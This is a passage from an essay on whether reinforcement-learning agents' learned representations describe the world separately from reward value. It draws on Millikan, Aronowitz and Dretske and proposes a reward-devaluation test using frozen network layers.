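Wijmans and colleagues needed a fairly powerful decoder to draw the floor plan, which is a weakness the table doesn't show. The box directions are also doubtful, because they describe the agent's own future and so model the "world" only if the world includes the agent.

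The condition on outputs is the most useful for the fused picture, because if a network outputs values, a variable that a simple function can read from them may be nothing more than value. But a variable can pass every condition and still be evaluative. For example, Stockfish's king-safety score is a humanly understandable function of the position, and it could be learned, emergent and causal, yet it combines facts with their importance for winning. Li and colleagues designed their criteria to rule out trivial representations, so separating facts from value needs a further test.

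### What a belief can do that a hen's call cannot

Millikan classifies representations by how a system uses them. Her example of a purely descriptive representation is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. Someone can use it to decide where to look when they want to stay dry, or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella she borrowed. For either use to succeed in the normal way, there must be an umbrella in the closet. The belief doesn't specify what to do, so it needs a desire or another belief to have any effect.

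Combining the two takes inference. The hen's call needs none, because its only proper effect is to bring the chicks to the food.

A map doesn't automatically pass this test. Millikan considers evidence that a honeybee watching another bee's dance marks the location of nectar on an inner map. She argues that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, then the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation, even though it has the format of a description.

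This is a serious problem for interpreting the decoding results. A Sokoban agent has one aim in every level, and its representation of a target is used only to get boxes there. The representation therefore resembles the nectar mark more than the umbrella belief, however accurately a probe locates the target. The agent's state-value output may also depend on the decoded routes, but this is hardly an independent use, because the value concerns the same reward.

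The blind agents do better, since each episode gives them a new goal. In the transplant experiment, one record of the walls served both the journey to the goal and the journey back, much as the umbrella belief serves two purposes. But Wijmans and colleagues had trained the second agent to use inherited memories, and both journeys were navigation tasks. The record passes Millikan's test within navigation, but nobody has shown that it could serve a different kind of task.

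### Whether reward makes every feature evaluative

The best argument for the view that representation and value are fused starts from how networks acquire their features. When a network is trained only on reward, training keeps a feature if it helps produce good values or actions. The agent that Cho and colleagues trained learned to group the digits 6 and 7 because both stood for predators, even though they look quite different. A network trained to survive other dangers would have grouped them differently. So even a description such as "this is a 6 or a 7" reflects what was good or bad for the agent.

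Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, makes a philosophical version of this argument about the state space, the set of states and options into which an agent divides its situation before choosing. She imagines Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself which of the two to have. Someone who asked whether to have spicy food would divide the same options differently and might eat something else. Aronowitz argues that Masha is ambivalent, and that her old values remain in the way she divides the possibilities.

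Three imaginary machines built for the same hedge mazes show how the divisions a machine makes are connected to its values. A machine that trims the hedges must represent their height. One that just has to find its way through needs only a floor plan, and one that clears the paths must represent the weight of obstacles. Someone who saw only these representations could guess what each machine was for.

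Aronowitz uses a measure that makes the influence of reward explicit. The value of a representation is the expected utility of the best plan an agent can make with it, minus a penalty for using it. Suppose a detailed representation gives a plan worth 10 and has a penalty of 4, while a coarse one gives a plan worth 8 and has a penalty of 1. The coarse one is better, by 7 to 6. If the environment stays the same but a new reward raises the worth of the detailed plan to 14 and leaves the coarse plan at 8, the detailed representation becomes better, by 10 to 7.

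*Goals And The Structure Of Experience* (2025) considers the possibility that the descriptive and evaluative aspects of a world model emerge together from an agent's goal, rather than starting as separate components. If so, we should not expect the agent to have any description of the world that is independent of its goal.

The reply is that a feature's origin doesn't determine its content. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2021) summarises a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske that supports this. When learning recruits a neural state to control behaviour because the state indicates some condition, the state acquires the function of representing that condition. Reward explains why learning recruited the state, but the state represents the condition. Similarly, a road atlas for lorry drivers lists the heights of bridges because tall lorries get stuck, but whether an entry of 4.2 metres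 is correct depends on the bridge, not on the drivers' interests.

Rusanen and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning aims at reward rather than accurate description, but they concede that a robot hand can pick up a leaf only if its control system takes account of the leaf's location, size and distance. These are facts about the leaf, even if the system tracks them only because doing so helps it earn reward.

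Aronowitz's argument also offers limited support for applying the defence to trained networks. She accepts that the state space of her maze-walking machine merely reflects the reward, because the designer derives it from the reward and the environment. But language, culture and past values also shape human state spaces, and these can conflict with what a person values now. A network trained on one unchanging reward seems closer to the machine, although its architecture and random starting weights also influence its features.

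The reply is convincing that a feature's content need not be evaluative. A blind agent's record of a wall can be wrong about the wall, whatever the goal is worth. The reply gives less reason to think the feature would be useful for other tasks. If 6 became prey while 7 remained a predator, an activation for "6 or 7" would still be accurate, but the agent could no longer choose the right action from it alone. Reward can therefore limit which facts an agent represents without making those facts evaluations.

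### A devaluation test for networks

An adapted devaluation test could measure how much of an agent's information remains useful when its reward changes. A researcher would train an agent on one reward, then change the reward, freeze the early layers and retrain only the layers above them. The less retraining the agent needs, the more information the frozen layers contain that is useful for both rewards.

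A new reward that reverses the old one would be too easy, because the agent could adapt to it using only the old action values. In the small maze with its goal at a1, the old values from b3 are 0.81 for "left" and "down" and 0.656 for "up" and "right". If a1 becomes a place to avoid, the agent can prefer the moves with the lowest old values.

Moving the goal to a4 is a better test. The best moves from b3 are now "left" and "up", but the old values tie "left" with "down" and "up" with "right", so neither the old ranking nor its reverse picks out the best moves. A retrained layer might still learn to recognise b3 from the pattern of all four old values, so the researcher should also train a copy of the new layers on those values alone. The frozen layers contain something more than value only if the new layers learn better or faster from them than the copy does from the values.

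Frozen layers with random weights are another essential comparison. Suppose an agent trained from scratch on the new reward needs 10 million steps to reach a certain score. With frozen layers from the old agent, it needs 2 million, an 80% reduction. If it needs 6 million with frozen random layers, half of that reduction doesn't depend on what the old agent learned. The random baseline can be very strong in practice. The Pong agent with three active units reached expert level on top of untrained convolutional layers.

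The final score matters as well as the speed. If the old layers had merged 6 and 7 completely, retraining the layers above them would not let the agent treat the two digits differently. Low savings would be ambiguous, because the frozen layers might contain the necessary information in a form that the new layers can't easily use. Freezing at several depths would help show where the network loses information or becomes specialized to the old reward.

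Unlike a rat in a devaluation experiment, the network in this test gets new experience with the new reward. Retraining can teach it a new way to use the old information, so a large saving would count against the hidden-layer reading of the fused picture but not against the use reading. Evidence against the use reading would require the agent to respond, before any retraining, to a reward outside the range it trained on.

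Some existing experiments contain parts of this design. The transplanted navigation memories are the closest, because one agent had to use a memory that came from another. Comparing them with empty and untrained memories, which showed a 13-point gain, was the right kind of comparison, but both agents had the same kind of reward.

Barreto and colleagues changed the reward more sharply, so that their coffee-and-food agent had to start avoiding food. But they designed the agent to keep the relevant quantities separate, so its early success doesn't show that ordinary training would separate them. Letcher and colleagues' plans for unseen goals have a different limitation, because an outside planner made them.

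LeWM, one of the systems that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested, learns to predict without any reward and receives a task only afterwards, so reward can't have selected its features. When it learned from images, though, its predictions were not accurate enough for a planner to earn high rewards, whereas the systems trained on reward could succeed with poor predictions. A description learned independently of any goal can in principle be used for any task, but it may be too inaccurate for a particular one.
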